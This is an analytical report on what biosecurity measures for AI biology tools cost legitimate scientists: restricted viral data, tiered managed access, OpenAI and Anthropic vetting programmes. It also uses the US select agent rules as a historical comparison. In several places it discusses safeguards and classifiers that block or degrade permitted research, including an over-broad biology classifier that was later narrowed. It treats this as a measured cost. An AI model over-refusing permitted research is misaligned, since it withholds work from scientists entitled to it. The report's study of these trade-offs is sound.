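At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing service where they send their code and can take out only checked results. Researchers can already study hospitals' patient records this way. But scientists could not take away a model trained on the most hazardous data, so colleagues elsewhere could not download it to check or improve it.

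Bloomfield and colleagues expect the rules to hinder research only slightly because they would cover only newly created data in a narrow category. They would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. They also argue that controlling the data would make it safer to release models openly, which would benefit scientists who don't need the restricted data.

Bloomfield and colleagues base their plan for reviews on lessons from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees control access to human genetic data. Those committees can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. Under the proposal, a scientist would classify a project's data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification within a guaranteed time. The scientist could appeal to a neutral body. Bloomfield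 and colleagues do not specify how many days the review could take, which matters to a laboratory waiting to start work.

They acknowledge that secure environments are expensive, especially with enough computing power to train AI, and ask the US Congress to fund one that small laboratories could use. Automated risk scores could also block legitimate work if they produced too many false positives. The expectation that the rules would hinder legitimate research only slightly is a judgement based on their design, since nobody has tried them.

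The proposal also relies on the untested assumption that models cannot learn what viruses do well from their sequences alone, so its upper levels restrict laboratory measurements of viral function. Bloomfield and colleagues note that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If sequences turn out to be enough, regulators would have to restrict sequence data more tightly, and many more scientists would need approval. Some of the evidence that data matter comes from the proposal's own signatories, who include all six researchers behind the Evo 2 experiment with restored data.

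### Would such controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?

Stephen Turner, a bioinformatician, raised this question about data controls. The proposal's main answer is the outbreak exemption, which would probably have covered most data on SARS-CoV-2 itself once officials recognised the outbreak as significant. It is less clear whether the exemption would have covered data from the first weeks. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, two months before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. Under the proposal, a new viral genome would start at BDL-1 or higher until somebody lifted the restriction.

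Data on related viruses are a bigger problem. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes a model that forecasts COVID-19 variants, trained on measurements of antibody evasion and on spike proteins from across the coronavirus family. The exemption applies to the pathogen causing the outbreak, and it is unclear whether it would extend to related viruses. Vaccine researchers also need those data before an outbreak, when no exemption applies.

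The answer also depends on when the rules would have started, because they cover only new data. Starting in late 2019 would have left nearly all earlier coronavirus research open, while starting after the SARS outbreak of 2003 could have restricted about 16 years of it. Approved scientists could still have used restricted data, so the delay would have been the time approval took. A few days would hardly have mattered, but a wait of months, as at the NIH, could have made an early warning about a variant useless.

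Restrictions could also worsen a shortage of good, standardised data, which scientists and policymakers already blame for slowing biological AI, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. Bloomfield's group thinks its scheme could help by encouraging common standards. That might be true for scientists with access, but the scheme's upper levels would close off laboratory measurements of viruses, which are slow and expensive to produce, to everyone else. Since the rules apply only to new data, this loss would start small and grow each year as the open data aged.

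## Surveys and programme rules: what vetting asks of researchers and tool makers

A developer can check who uses a design tool instead of leaving hazardous data out of it. Approved virologists then get a tool that works on viruses, but they have to apply for it, and somebody has to pay for the checks. Sending test questions to a model can't measure these burdens. The evidence comes mainly from interviews, one small survey and the programmes' published rules, which contain more about what vetting requires of people than about how much research they lose because of it.

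### How NTI would match checks to risk

Carter's framework for managed access, which NTI published in January 2026, sorts design tools into four risk levels. The checks depend on the level and on how the user gets the tool. Someone who downloads a full model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), can alter it, remove its guardrails and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. The developer can monitor use through an API, so API users face the checks for one level lower.

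| Risk level | Example of a tool | Checks before downloading it | Checks before using it by API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | None | None |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, without laboratory validation | Email or phone; affiliation | None |
| 3, medium | Designs gene-therapy viruses that evade existing immunity | As for level 2, plus firmer proof of identity and a link to the scientific community | Email or phone; affiliation |
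| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | As for level 3, plus evidence of a specific project | As for downloading a level 3 tool |

Members of a gene-therapy laboratory might need only a university email address to send requests to the level 3 tool in the table. To download and adapt the tool, they might also have to take a video call or show government identification, and point to their publications or conference talks.

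Level 4 adds checks such as grant paperwork, evidence that the institution supports the project, or a call to a colleague who knows the plans. DNA-synthesis companies often ask for more when a customer orders a sequence resembling a pathogen's, including signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. Level 4 would be mostly familiar to a virologist who orders such DNA, but it might be entirely new to a computational biologist who works only with data.

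Evo 2, the genome model whose makers left out viral data, resembles the level 2 example. Under the framework, its makers would have asked for an email address and an affiliation before anyone downloaded it, but they released it to everybody. Many of Carter's interviewees thought that such a simple registration would not significantly burden users. The interviewees were experts in biosecurity, AI and biology, not a sample of the people who would fill in the form.

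Developers would mostly have to assign the risk levels themselves. Carter acknowledges that no established method exists for doing so and that many developers lack the expertise for a full assessment. A cautious developer could easily rate a tool one level too high, and anyone who wanted to download it would then face an extra round of checks.

The framework is also meant to make access fair. According to Carter, measures of legitimacy often favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Applicants without an institutional email address could instead show that they belong to a relevant group or give a reasonable explanation of their affiliation. One interviewee wanted a person, not an automated check, to weigh this information. But human reviewers are slower and more expensive, and giving them more discretion makes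 it harder for platforms to apply their criteria consistently, which Carter also calls for.

Hosted access could help poorer laboratories in another way. Running a large model takes powerful computers and some programming skill, so a free download may be useless to a scientist who has neither. A well-designed API supplies the computers and is easier to use. For that scientist, a hosted tool with a short form to fill in could be better than open release.

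Even a short form could deter some people. One interviewee pointed out that scientists may hesitate to identify themselves if their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

### What hosting and vetting would cost tool makers

Rivera (2025) argues in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* that managed access is not the most appropriate control for current design tools. Rivera wrote the paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research organisation, after informal interviews with ten specialists. The paper appeared four months before NTI's framework.

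Academic groups develop many of these tools. To control access, a group would have to pay for servers, build an API, maintain it and decide which applicants to trust, probably without extra money or staff. Rivera considers the cost prohibitive for most academic groups but gives no figure.

Carter's case studies also suggest that the cost of hosting depends heavily on who does it. Smaller organisations named cloud-computing fees, legal fees and staff time as costs. One small foundation that shares biological datasets spent significant time and legal fees on its access arrangements, although these were mainly meant to protect contributors' right to publish first. Staff at US national laboratories, by contrast, were confident that they already had the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures they would need.

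Academics also get little credit for this work. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a response to NTI's framework by an academic at the University of Virginia who serves on promotion committees, warns that most committees would not see a managed release as a meaningful contribution. They took years to recognise open-source software as a meaningful contribution. A young researcher who vetted users could therefore get less credit than a colleague who posted a model online, despite doing more work.

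Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, warn that if access controls were mandatory, a small group unable to run them might make its model unavailable to everyone. Scientists would then lose the model without having had a chance to apply for access.

Rivera's other main objection concerns researchers who build on existing tools. Biologists often improve a general model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on data about one task and so changing its weights. If the developer offers only an API, they usually can't do this, and other groups can't easily connect the model to their own software or check how it works. Curtis and colleagues cite researchers who designed new proteins by running AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, in reverse. This required access to the model's internals.

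NTI's framework partly answers this objection. Approved users could download the full model at every risk level, and Carter notes that some APIs allow fine-tuning. But the licence for a level 3 or 4 tool would forbid users from sharing it. A laboratory that improved such a tool presumably couldn't post the improved version for others, who would each have to apply for the original and repeat the work.

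Carter and Rivera agree more than their conclusions suggest. Carter wants funders to provide free or cheap hosting, and Rivera accepts that more capable tools may soon merit controls. They disagree mainly about whether the danger from present tools is clear enough to act on. Rivera argues that without agreed accounts of how someone could misuse a design tool, nobody can say which tools need checks or who should have to pass them. Carter offers misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool as a starting point.

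Rivera proposes that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories host high-risk models, which would spare universities most of the expense. But some of Carter's interviewees thought scientists in other countries might find it difficult to take part in a platform run by the US government.

Vetting people once could also reduce paperwork. Rivera's model for this is All of Us, a US programme that gives researchers access to health and genetic data. The researcher's institution signs an agreement, and the researcher completes training, passes an exam and accepts a code of conduct. After that, a new project needs only a new workspace and a description of the research.

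These sources are not independent, because Rivera's ten interviewees include Carter, Curtis and Johnson. The sources' agreement that hosting is expensive is therefore weaker evidence than three separate findings would be. None of the sources compares the budgets of groups that did and did not manage access.

### A small survey of protein designers

Curtis and colleagues also ran a survey for the Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develop software for predicting and designing proteins. In November 2024 they displayed a code for the survey on an auditorium screen at the consortium's European conference and later posted the survey in its online chat space. Between 48 and 54 people answered each question, and about three-quarters of the responses came from the conference.

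Respondents' opinions varied widely on whether safety or security concerns sometimes justify limiting access to protein design tools. Most did not find the reasons given for past limits credible. Roughly half had seen at least one publication whose safety or security implications concerned them.

These answers are compatible, because a researcher may accept that some limits are justified and still suspect a company of using security as an excuse for commercial secrecy. The dispute over AlphaFold 3 had strengthened that suspicion. Clearer reasons for the limits might persuade such a researcher, but not one who rejects limits altogether.

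The survey's 51 respondents were far from a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Most respondents worked in Europe, and all had some connection to one software community. They also chose whether to take part, so people with strong views on restrictions may have been more likely to answer. A majority felt confident that they could assess the security risks of their own work, but the survey did not test whether they could.

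The survey's more basic limitation for estimating costs is that it covered attitudes, not hours of paperwork, delays or abandoned projects. It also took place before OpenAI and Anthropic opened their current vetting programmes. Nobody appears to have published a newer survey of working scientists on these questions.

### How scientists get access to frontier models

Anthropic vets scientists through its Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI has one programme for its general models, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and another for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life-science research. The table shows the rules as of November 2026.

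| Programme | Who may apply | What applicants must show | What approval opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science researchers; unclear whether they need an organisation behind them | No list on the Mythos 5.2 product page | Mythos 5.2, with safeguards suited to professional research |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations doing biology research | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, and a purpose that fits the institution's mission | General models, for approved biology work |
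| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements; laboratories at US universities | Organisation's identity, research plans and intended use | Everyday research (Discovery tier) or frontier biology (Research tier) |

### Anthropic's programme

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to give selected researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. By 27 August it had enrolled the programme's first participants, in partnership with the US government. In September the programme was still open only by invitation to selected US organisations, R&D World reported. By November life-science researchers could apply.

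A life scientist without an invitation therefore waited at least 12 weeks after Fable 5's launch, and perhaps five months, for Anthropic to open the programme to applications. Any wait for a decision was additional.

Anthropic's own work shows what outside scientists may have missed. *Claude accelerates protein design*, from August, presents protein designs that the company produced with Mythos and Opus models. It also describes an access programme for scientists as one of the company's highest priorities.

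Approved scientists get safeguards designed for professional research and development, while Mythos's other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic's published results on Terminal-Bench-Science, the test of research tasks, give some idea of the benefit. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 74.6%. That 0.7-point gap is much smaller than the standard error of about four points that Anthropic gave for the test in September. The average could still hide a large loss on biology if few of the tasks triggered the biology safeguards.

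The other result is more relevant to drug researchers. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the older Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards switched off. The scores are close, so a protein designer who gets approval may benefit more from the relaxed safeguards than from the stronger model. Anthropic gave no score for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, which an unapproved scientist would need to make the comparison.

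Approval can also mean giving up some privacy. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Until it finishes building a system that would monitor data in the customer's own storage, the only exception it names is for cybersecurity customers who already have zero-retention agreements. A drug company with secret compounds may therefore have to accept 30-day retention on Mythos, which eligible business customers can avoid on Fable.

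### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's programme for its general models covers work ranging from vaccine development and public health to supervised science teaching. On the application form, OpenAI asks about reporting channels for misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person responsible for monitoring access. Approved organisations must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. They must also cover OpenAI's costs from claims over use that broke the terms, unless they are government bodies that cannot legally agree to this. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

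A large drug company probably has lawyers and security staff who deal with such terms every week. At a university, the scientist who wants the model usually can't sign them, so the application has to go through administrators who have other priorities. The delay may depend more on the university than on OpenAI.

GPT-Rosalind has two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research covers frontier biology, and its newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, is open only to a limited set of organisations. A laboratory with Discovery access needs another review to get Research access, so OpenAI may vet the same scientists twice.

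OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lays out the steps for an institution:

1. Someone with authority to represent the organisation verifies its identity and describes the research and intended use.
2. OpenAI reviews the application and decides which tier the organisation qualifies for.
3. An owner or administrator of the organisation's account accepts the terms and prices and authorises activation.
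4. The account's owner gives individual researchers permission to use the model.

One approval doesn't cover a whole university, so other departments and laboratories may have to apply separately, as may a group that wants to use the model through the API. For the GPT-Rosalind preview, OpenAI's *Request access* also sets conditions on the applicant's organisation, including clear public benefit, "enterprise-grade" security and a named person accountable for safety. Whoever submits the form has to pass a government identity check.

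Laboratories at US universities can use a separate Academic Plan with free seats. The plan doesn't include API access, and OpenAI warns that its privacy arrangements for large customers don't automatically apply. Approval for GPT-Rosalind doesn't by itself turn on zero data retention either. A laboratory working with patients' genetic data would have to check those terms before uploading anything.

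### Universities as guarantors

A university can tell more easily than an AI developer whether an email from one of its small laboratories is genuine. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose that universities, companies and other research institutions vouch for their own researchers, much as US institutions already share responsibility for access under the select agent rules. The idea comes from "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify their clients' identities.

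Under the proposal, a scientist applies to their institution, which confirms their identity, role and intended use of the tool. The company hosting the tool keeps a list of institutions it trusts and gives access to the people they endorse. It then screens the tool's outputs for resemblance to known pathogens and watches for behaviour that doesn't match the stated purpose. The institution shares the consequences if one of its users misuses the tool.

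Feldman and colleagues expect little inconvenience, because researchers already seek approval for grants and laboratory work and would need institutional approval only once. That is plausible for someone who studies mitochondria, but the paper's own example suggests more trouble for virologists. The system would flag an influenza vaccine researcher's sequences because they resemble viral proteins, and the host could freeze them until a reviewer confirmed that the work matched the declared purpose. Unless reviewers remembered earlier decisions, the same researcher could face this delay repeatedly.

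Institutions also have a reason to turn down unusual requests, even when they have no particular suspicion. An institution that repeatedly endorses problematic users could lose access for everyone who works there, and hosts would share lists of those they had excluded. A university risks much less by refusing a legitimate applicant.

This could be hardest on independent researchers. The proposal lets institutions sponsor outsiders, including visiting scholars and people with no affiliation, but the sponsor would take responsibility for them. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of possible risk, so a researcher whom three universities declined to sponsor because of the paperwork could look suspicious.

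Feldman and colleagues argue that people outside institutions have little reason for unsupervised use of tools that can design pandemic agents. They add that most designs are useless until they are tested in a laboratory, which generally requires an affiliation or collaboration. The argument is fairly strong for the most dangerous tools, but their scheme would also cover lower-risk systems such as small protein models, with easier conditions for the institution. Carter's framework for NTI would let anyone use a level 1 or 2 tool through an API without checks, so an independent researcher would lose far less access than under Feldman's scheme.

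The proposal lets each host decide review times and how appeals work. Nobody appears to have tried the full scheme, so its claim of minimal inconvenience is a prediction.

### Documented and predicted exclusions

Programme rules show who can't apply. Claims that other people are excluded are predictions, because those people are allowed to apply but might fail the checks or give up.

| Group | Documented rule | Predicted effect |
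|---|---|---|
| Students | A laboratory's head or designated lead must apply for GPT-Rosalind's Academic Plan | Students outside a participating laboratory have nobody to apply for them |
| Independent researchers | OpenAI's programmes admit organisations | Institutions decline to sponsor people they don't know |
| Small firms | They may not build GPT-Rosalind into products for customers | They lack the security systems or staff to qualify |
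| Scientists outside the US | The Academic Plan covers only US universities; in September, Anthropic's programme covered only US organisations | Reviewers distrust unfamiliar institutions, especially in poorer countries |

The documented rule makes students dependent on their supervisors more than it excludes them. A doctoral student, however qualified, can get access only if their supervisor joins the Academic Plan. Anthropic's discounted subscriptions for scientists work similarly, since the head of a laboratory has to qualify before adding its members. Any researcher can apply for Anthropic's research credits, worth up to $50,000 per project, but in August those credits did not give researchers access to Fable for biology research.

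It is less clear whether researchers without an institution can qualify for Anthropic's programme. In September Anthropic referred to vetted "individuals and organizations". Its Mythos 5.2 product page mentions vetted organisations in some places and vetted life scientists in another. OpenAI requires applicants to its general programme to prove an organisational affiliation, which rules out anyone without a company or institution.

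Small firms can apply to OpenAI if they have a qualifying agreement. The ban on customer-facing products applies to firms of all sizes, but it probably matters most to start-ups whose whole business is selling software to biologists. It is unknown whether small firms fail the security requirements more often.

Restrictions based on country affect rich and poor countries alike. Laboratories in Oxford and Nairobi are both ineligible for the Academic Plan. Either could ask for GPT-Rosalind under a paid agreement, but the Nairobi laboratory is less likely to be able to afford it. The bias that Carter's interviewees described would add to this disadvantage, but no published figures show whether reviewers at OpenAI or Anthropic reject such applicants more often.

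Some of these barriers have fallen within months. When GPT-Rosalind launched in April 2026, OpenAI admitted only qualified enterprise customers in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. The plan for US university laboratories came later. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* also offers free API use to researchers, public health teams and other groups working on defences such as disease surveillance. Anthropic said in September that it was coordinating with the US government to admit international partners, but its Mythos 5.2 product page does not show whether it has admitted any.

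### Missing figures on approvals and delays

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many scientists have applied, how many it has approved or how long a decision takes. OpenAI's help page gives only two durations, both for steps after approval: a two-week preview period for administrators and up to five minutes for changed permissions to take effect. That leaves scientists planning a grant or an experiment without a figure for the time from application to first use, including any delay inside their own institution.

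An approval rate alone could make a programme look less burdensome than it is. Suppose 1,000 laboratories could benefit from a restricted model. Of these, 400 see the form and decide not to apply, and the developer approves 540 of the other 600. The developer could truthfully report a 90% approval rate, although 46% of the laboratories that could benefit have no access.

Figures that separated applicants by country, type of institution and career stage, and counted the applications people started but did not finish, would be more useful because they would show whether the predicted exclusions are happening. OpenAI already lets institutions track their applications online, so it probably has the dates needed to calculate a typical wait.

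## Publication records: pathogen research before and after the US select agent rules

Vetting for AI models is too new to have had a measurable effect on the scientific literature, but the US select agent rules, which control who may work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, have applied in some form since 1997. In 2010, Dias and colleagues, a team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, published a rare attempt to estimate from research output how much such vetting hinders science. Their paper, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compared the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola with the money spent on that research, before and after Congress tightened the rules.

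### What the laws required

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. Morse (2015) explains in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* that no law then prohibited anyone from acquiring them. Congress passed one in 1996, and from April 1997 laboratories had to register before they shipped or received a listed agent, but not if they only kept one. So the government probably had no complete list of the laboratories that held the anthrax bacterium when somebody mailed its spores in 2001 and killed five people.

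Two further laws closed this gap. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain people from possessing select agents, including anyone charged with or convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, users of illegal drugs, and people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. It also barred nationals of countries that the US government lists as supporters of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents.

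The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended the registration requirement to everyone who possesses or uses a listed agent, and added crop and livestock pathogens to the list. A laboratory may give access only to people with a legitimate need, and it must send their names and fingerprints to the government for a background check. It must also secure the agents, keep records and admit inspectors. By the end of 2012, the government had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities.

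### Papers per million dollars

After the rules took effect, annual papers on both pathogens increased markedly, research funding grew, and new scientists entered the field, although many of them soon left. The number of papers per million dollars fell. The table gives the figures Morse reports and the rise in cost per paper that they imply.

| Organism | Under the rules | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise relative to *Klebsiella* |
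|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bacillus anthracis* (anthrax) | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | – |

An anthrax paper cost about $59,000 before 2002 and about $333,000 afterwards. But papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules do not cover and that Dias and colleagues used as a control, also became more expensive. Something besides the rules was raising the price of microbiology. Dividing by the rise for *Klebsiella* removes whatever affected all three organisms equally:

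Anthrax: (17 ÷ 3) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) = 5.67 ÷ 1.53 = 3.7

Ebola: (14 ÷ 6) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) = 2.33 ÷ 1.53 = 1.5

For Ebola, the general trend accounts for about half of the proportional increase. The results are also less precise than they look. If the published figures are rounded to whole numbers, the adjusted rise could, from rounding alone, be anywhere from 2.9-fold to 4.8-fold for anthrax and from 1.3-fold to 1.8-fold for Ebola.

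The unadjusted figures got the publicity. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* quotes Casman's estimate of "maybe a factor of 5" for anthrax and 2 for Ebola. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* also gives a twofold to fivefold increase.

### Other reasons for the rise

Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and had helped design the original rules, argues that the rules can't account for the whole increase. One of his objections is that universities were making scientists charge more of their salaries to research grants. The *Klebsiella* comparison probably controls for most of that effect, since this change should have affected all microbiologists. It doesn't control for the several changes specific to research on potential weapons.

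The largest was a surge in funding. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a major US funder of this research, spent $42 million on biodefence in 2001 and $187 million in 2002, according to its *Ebright QAs* (2005). Papers appear years after the grants that pay for them, so a sudden increase in funding can make a field look inefficient.

Suppose a field receives $10 million a year and publishes 100 papers a year, each three years after the money arrives. Funding then rises to $40 million a year. The field still publishes 100 papers a year for the next three years, then 400 a year after that. In the first six years after the increase, it publishes 1,500 papers for $240 million, or 6.25 per million dollars instead of 10. The cost per paper seems to have risen 1.6-fold, although researchers are as productive as before.

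The rules may cause some of that delay. Wilkie, in *Today's World*, describes an anthrax project with $3 million from the Department of Defense whose leader, Nancy Connell, spent most of the next three years trying to obtain the bacterial strain. A project like that adds to spending long before it produces any papers.

The research also shifted towards vaccines and treatments, which received much of the new money. Researchers cannot ethically infect people with Ebola to test these, so US regulators accept evidence from animals whose disease closely resembles the human one. Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, explain that these animal studies need more staff and much more documentation than basic research, and compete with it for scarce laboratory space. A large animal study may produce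 a single paper, so a shift towards such work would lower the number of papers per dollar even without any vetting.

The federal government also paid to build 13 regional and 2 national high-containment laboratories, according to Jonsson, Cole and colleagues (2013) in *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*. If the funding totals included any of that money, they would overstate what scientists spent on research. Some non-research spending was itself an effect of the rules, though, according to Casman's interviewees, who said that research money was going to guards, cameras and walls.

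Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their funding data were not very reliable. They had to assemble the totals from a National Institutes of Health database and a RAND Corporation database, and any error in the totals would directly affect the result.

### How much the rules explain

The same laws covered both pathogens, but the adjusted increase was 3.7-fold for anthrax and only 1.5-fold for Ebola. If the rules multiplied costs equally for both, they could explain at most a 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the anthrax increase would then come from something specific to that pathogen, most likely the funding that followed the anthrax letters. Alternatively, the rules may have changed less at Ebola laboratories, which already worked under the strictest containment.

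Researchers' accounts of their time allow a rough check on the 3.7-fold rise in cost per paper. One select agent researcher later estimated that administrative work took up 20% to 25% of his time. If a scientist loses a quarter of the working week and nothing else changes, the cost per paper rises by a third (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33). Some of Casman's interviewees said their projects took twice as long, which would roughly double the cost. For lost time alone to explain the 3.7-fold rise, compliance would have to take up 73% of the week.

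These accounts leave out spending on equipment, and people annoyed by paperwork may overestimate its burden. Still, the accounts suggest that the rules made a paper cost between a third more and twice as much. That range is a judgement from thin evidence, but the fivefold figure is almost certainly too high an estimate of what vetting and security cost.

Papers per dollar can also miss burdens on research. Universities pay for much of their security out of their own budgets, and that spending may not appear in research funding totals. The ratio also doesn't count scientists who chose another subject.

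### Direct costs, indirect effects and downstream consequences

Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues tried to describe these missing costs in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018). They interviewed researchers, safety officers, companies and public health laboratories about the select agent rules, including a major tightening in 2012, after Dias's study. That revision created a "Tier 1" for the most dangerous agents and required three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and continuing assessment of every worker for that tier.

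The team distinguishes three levels of impact. Direct costs are the time, money and frustration of complying. Indirect effects are what people and institutions give up because of those costs. Downstream consequences are the resulting losses in the country's ability to prepare for attacks and outbreaks.

A new employee's basic background check takes one to a few months for a US citizen and can take much longer for a foreigner. Until it clears, an approved colleague must escort the employee whenever they are near the agents, so the laboratory pays a salary for little select agent research. Some laboratories have therefore stopped hiring foreigners. Many institutions have also limited the number of people in their programmes, and several have ended or sharply cut visits by outside scientists. As a result, fewer people learn to handle these pathogens, which could leave too few specialists in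 an emergency.

Other waits are longer, but the select agent laws are not always the reason. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, told Grant that clearance took about a month in 1998 and six to nine months by 2010. The Army had added its own requirements. Shurtleff and colleagues report that federal background investigations take 3 to 24 months, and at some institutions these include the investigation for a top-secret clearance.

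Under a 2017 rule, laboratories had to prove that their methods for killing a select agent worked before they could treat the dead material as harmless. Proving this cost from about $100,000 for two agents to several million dollars for a larger collection, and the money came out of research budgets. Nearly a year later, several virus laboratories still had no approved method, so their scientists couldn't take killed samples out of high containment for further experiments.

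Berger and colleagues report that a graduate degree involving select agents takes one to two years longer than average. When regulators added the original SARS virus to the list in 2012, many researchers closed their programmes on it and moved to unlisted pathogens. Some veterinary laboratories stopped testing for select agents because they feared penalties for paperwork mistakes, which could delay the discovery of animal outbreaks.

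Whole institutions also withdrew their registrations, 27 in 2015 and 16 in 2016. The number registered fell from 291 to 276 in 2016, so about one institution must have joined that year. Some left for reasons other than the rules, such as changing their research focus or moving the work elsewhere. But academics told the team that their universities had hired few or no select agent researchers in recent years while still hiring people to study tuberculosis. Tuberculosis research also requires high containment, but tuberculosis isn't on the select agent list, so the rules are a more likely explanation than the cost of high-containment laboratories.

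This seems to contradict Dias and colleagues, who found that more institutions were working on these pathogens after 2002, but the findings cover different periods. A surge of new funding in the earlier one may have hidden a deterrent effect that became visible once funding levelled off and the rules tightened again.

The interviews show that each kind of loss occurs, but not how often. Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people and did not try to total the losses. They found some figures on money and administrative time, but hardly any on lost staff or knowledge. The evidence is weakest for the downstream consequences, because it consists mostly of what the interviewees and experts expected to happen.

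### What official estimates of hours include

US agencies must estimate how much time their forms take. The CDC does this for the select agent rules when it asks the White House budget office for permission to keep collecting the information, as in a Federal Register (2020) notice. These estimates include time spent preparing, submitting and keeping records, but not the months a new employee waits for clearance or an extra year in a student's training.

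People could easily lose many times more working time waiting for approval than filling in the form. The background check was valid for five years until 2012 and has been valid for three years since, so 13,000 approved people means about 4,300 renewals a year. As a hypothetical example, if each renewal took an hour, the national total would be 4,300 hours a year, or the working time of about two people. If 1,300 of the 13,000 were new each year and each waited two months for approval, their combined wait would be almost 220 years. The actual loss would be smaller because they can do other work in the meantime.

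### Evidence since 2020

Newer work has not produced a better estimate. In *Trimming tiers* (2025), Wells, Grisham and Parker argue that the rules discourage research because a group can study another organism instead. They support this largely with earlier literature, including Dias's study. They also point out that the government has no mechanism for evaluating whether the rules reduce the risk.

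The available security data can't settle that either. Morse cites a review of incident reports from 2004 to 2010 that found no thefts and one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. That record is reassuring, but laboratories did not have to report the same way before the rules, so there is no earlier rate to compare it with.

France could offer a useful test. It adopted some of the world's strictest pathogen rules, backed by criminal penalties. *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* calls for an evaluation of their long-term effect on anthrax research. Comparing France with a country that has looser rules and similar funding would avoid some of the problems caused by the American spending surge.

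### From pathogens to software

Many of the costs of the select agent rules come from physical requirements, such as building three barriers around a pathogen, counting vials and proving that a virus is dead. AI developers don't impose these requirements on laboratories, and costs would be considerably lower without them, so neither the 3.7-fold nor the 1.5-fold increase is a forecast for AI vetting.

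The background check is the closest equivalent to AI vetting, and scientists saw value in it despite the delays. In a survey that Morse cites, respondents rated it the most effective part of the rules, and 93.4% of investigators agreed that these agents should be regulated. Many also worried that accidentally breaking a rule would damage their careers.

The reactions of institutions probably carry over to AI better than the sums of money. A university that limits its select agent staff to save on checks might also limit how many people it puts forward for a restricted model. Fear of penalties could have the same effect on a small college as it had on veterinary laboratories. In both cases, scientists can also switch to something less regulated, such as a harmless relative of a pathogen or a weaker AI model, but their results may be less useful.

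Delay could matter more for software than for pathogens. Anthrax bacteria will be much the same after a nine-month wait, but two newer versions appeared within five months of Claude Fable 5's launch in June 2026. A single approval that covered later models would reduce the loss from waiting. AI vetting could also affect far more people than the 13,000 whom the government had approved for select agents, because a general model is useful in almost every laboratory, so a small burden on each person could add up to a larger total.

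Developers can quickly correct an excessive restriction on software. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in eight weeks. The US government did not separate the most dangerous select agents from the rest until 2012, and Wells and colleagues found no published criteria for moving an agent to the lower tier or taking it off the list. However, regulators do sometimes remove agents. In January 2024 they proposed dropping three species of *Brucella* that had been listed for more than a decade (Federal Register, 2024), and by March 2025 those species were off the list.

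## Comparing the two kinds of cost on one scale

Nobody can add a percentage of refused requests to an hour of paperwork, a prediction score or a number of papers per million dollars. Finding out whether novices or experts lose more means converting these into one unit, and money is the most practical choice. For refusals, a simple measure is:

Yearly cost = users × relevant requests each × share blocked × share not recovered elsewhere × value of a request

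A person recovers a blocked request by getting a good enough answer some other way, such as from a fallback model, a rival chatbot or a colleague. For vetting, the measure is:

Yearly cost = applicants × hours each × value of an hour + cost of delay + lost work of people excluded

Many researchers should be counted in both formulas because they can't get answers until they are approved. The first formula can also cover a design tool trained without viral data, if a useless prediction counts as a blocked request.

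### A worked example

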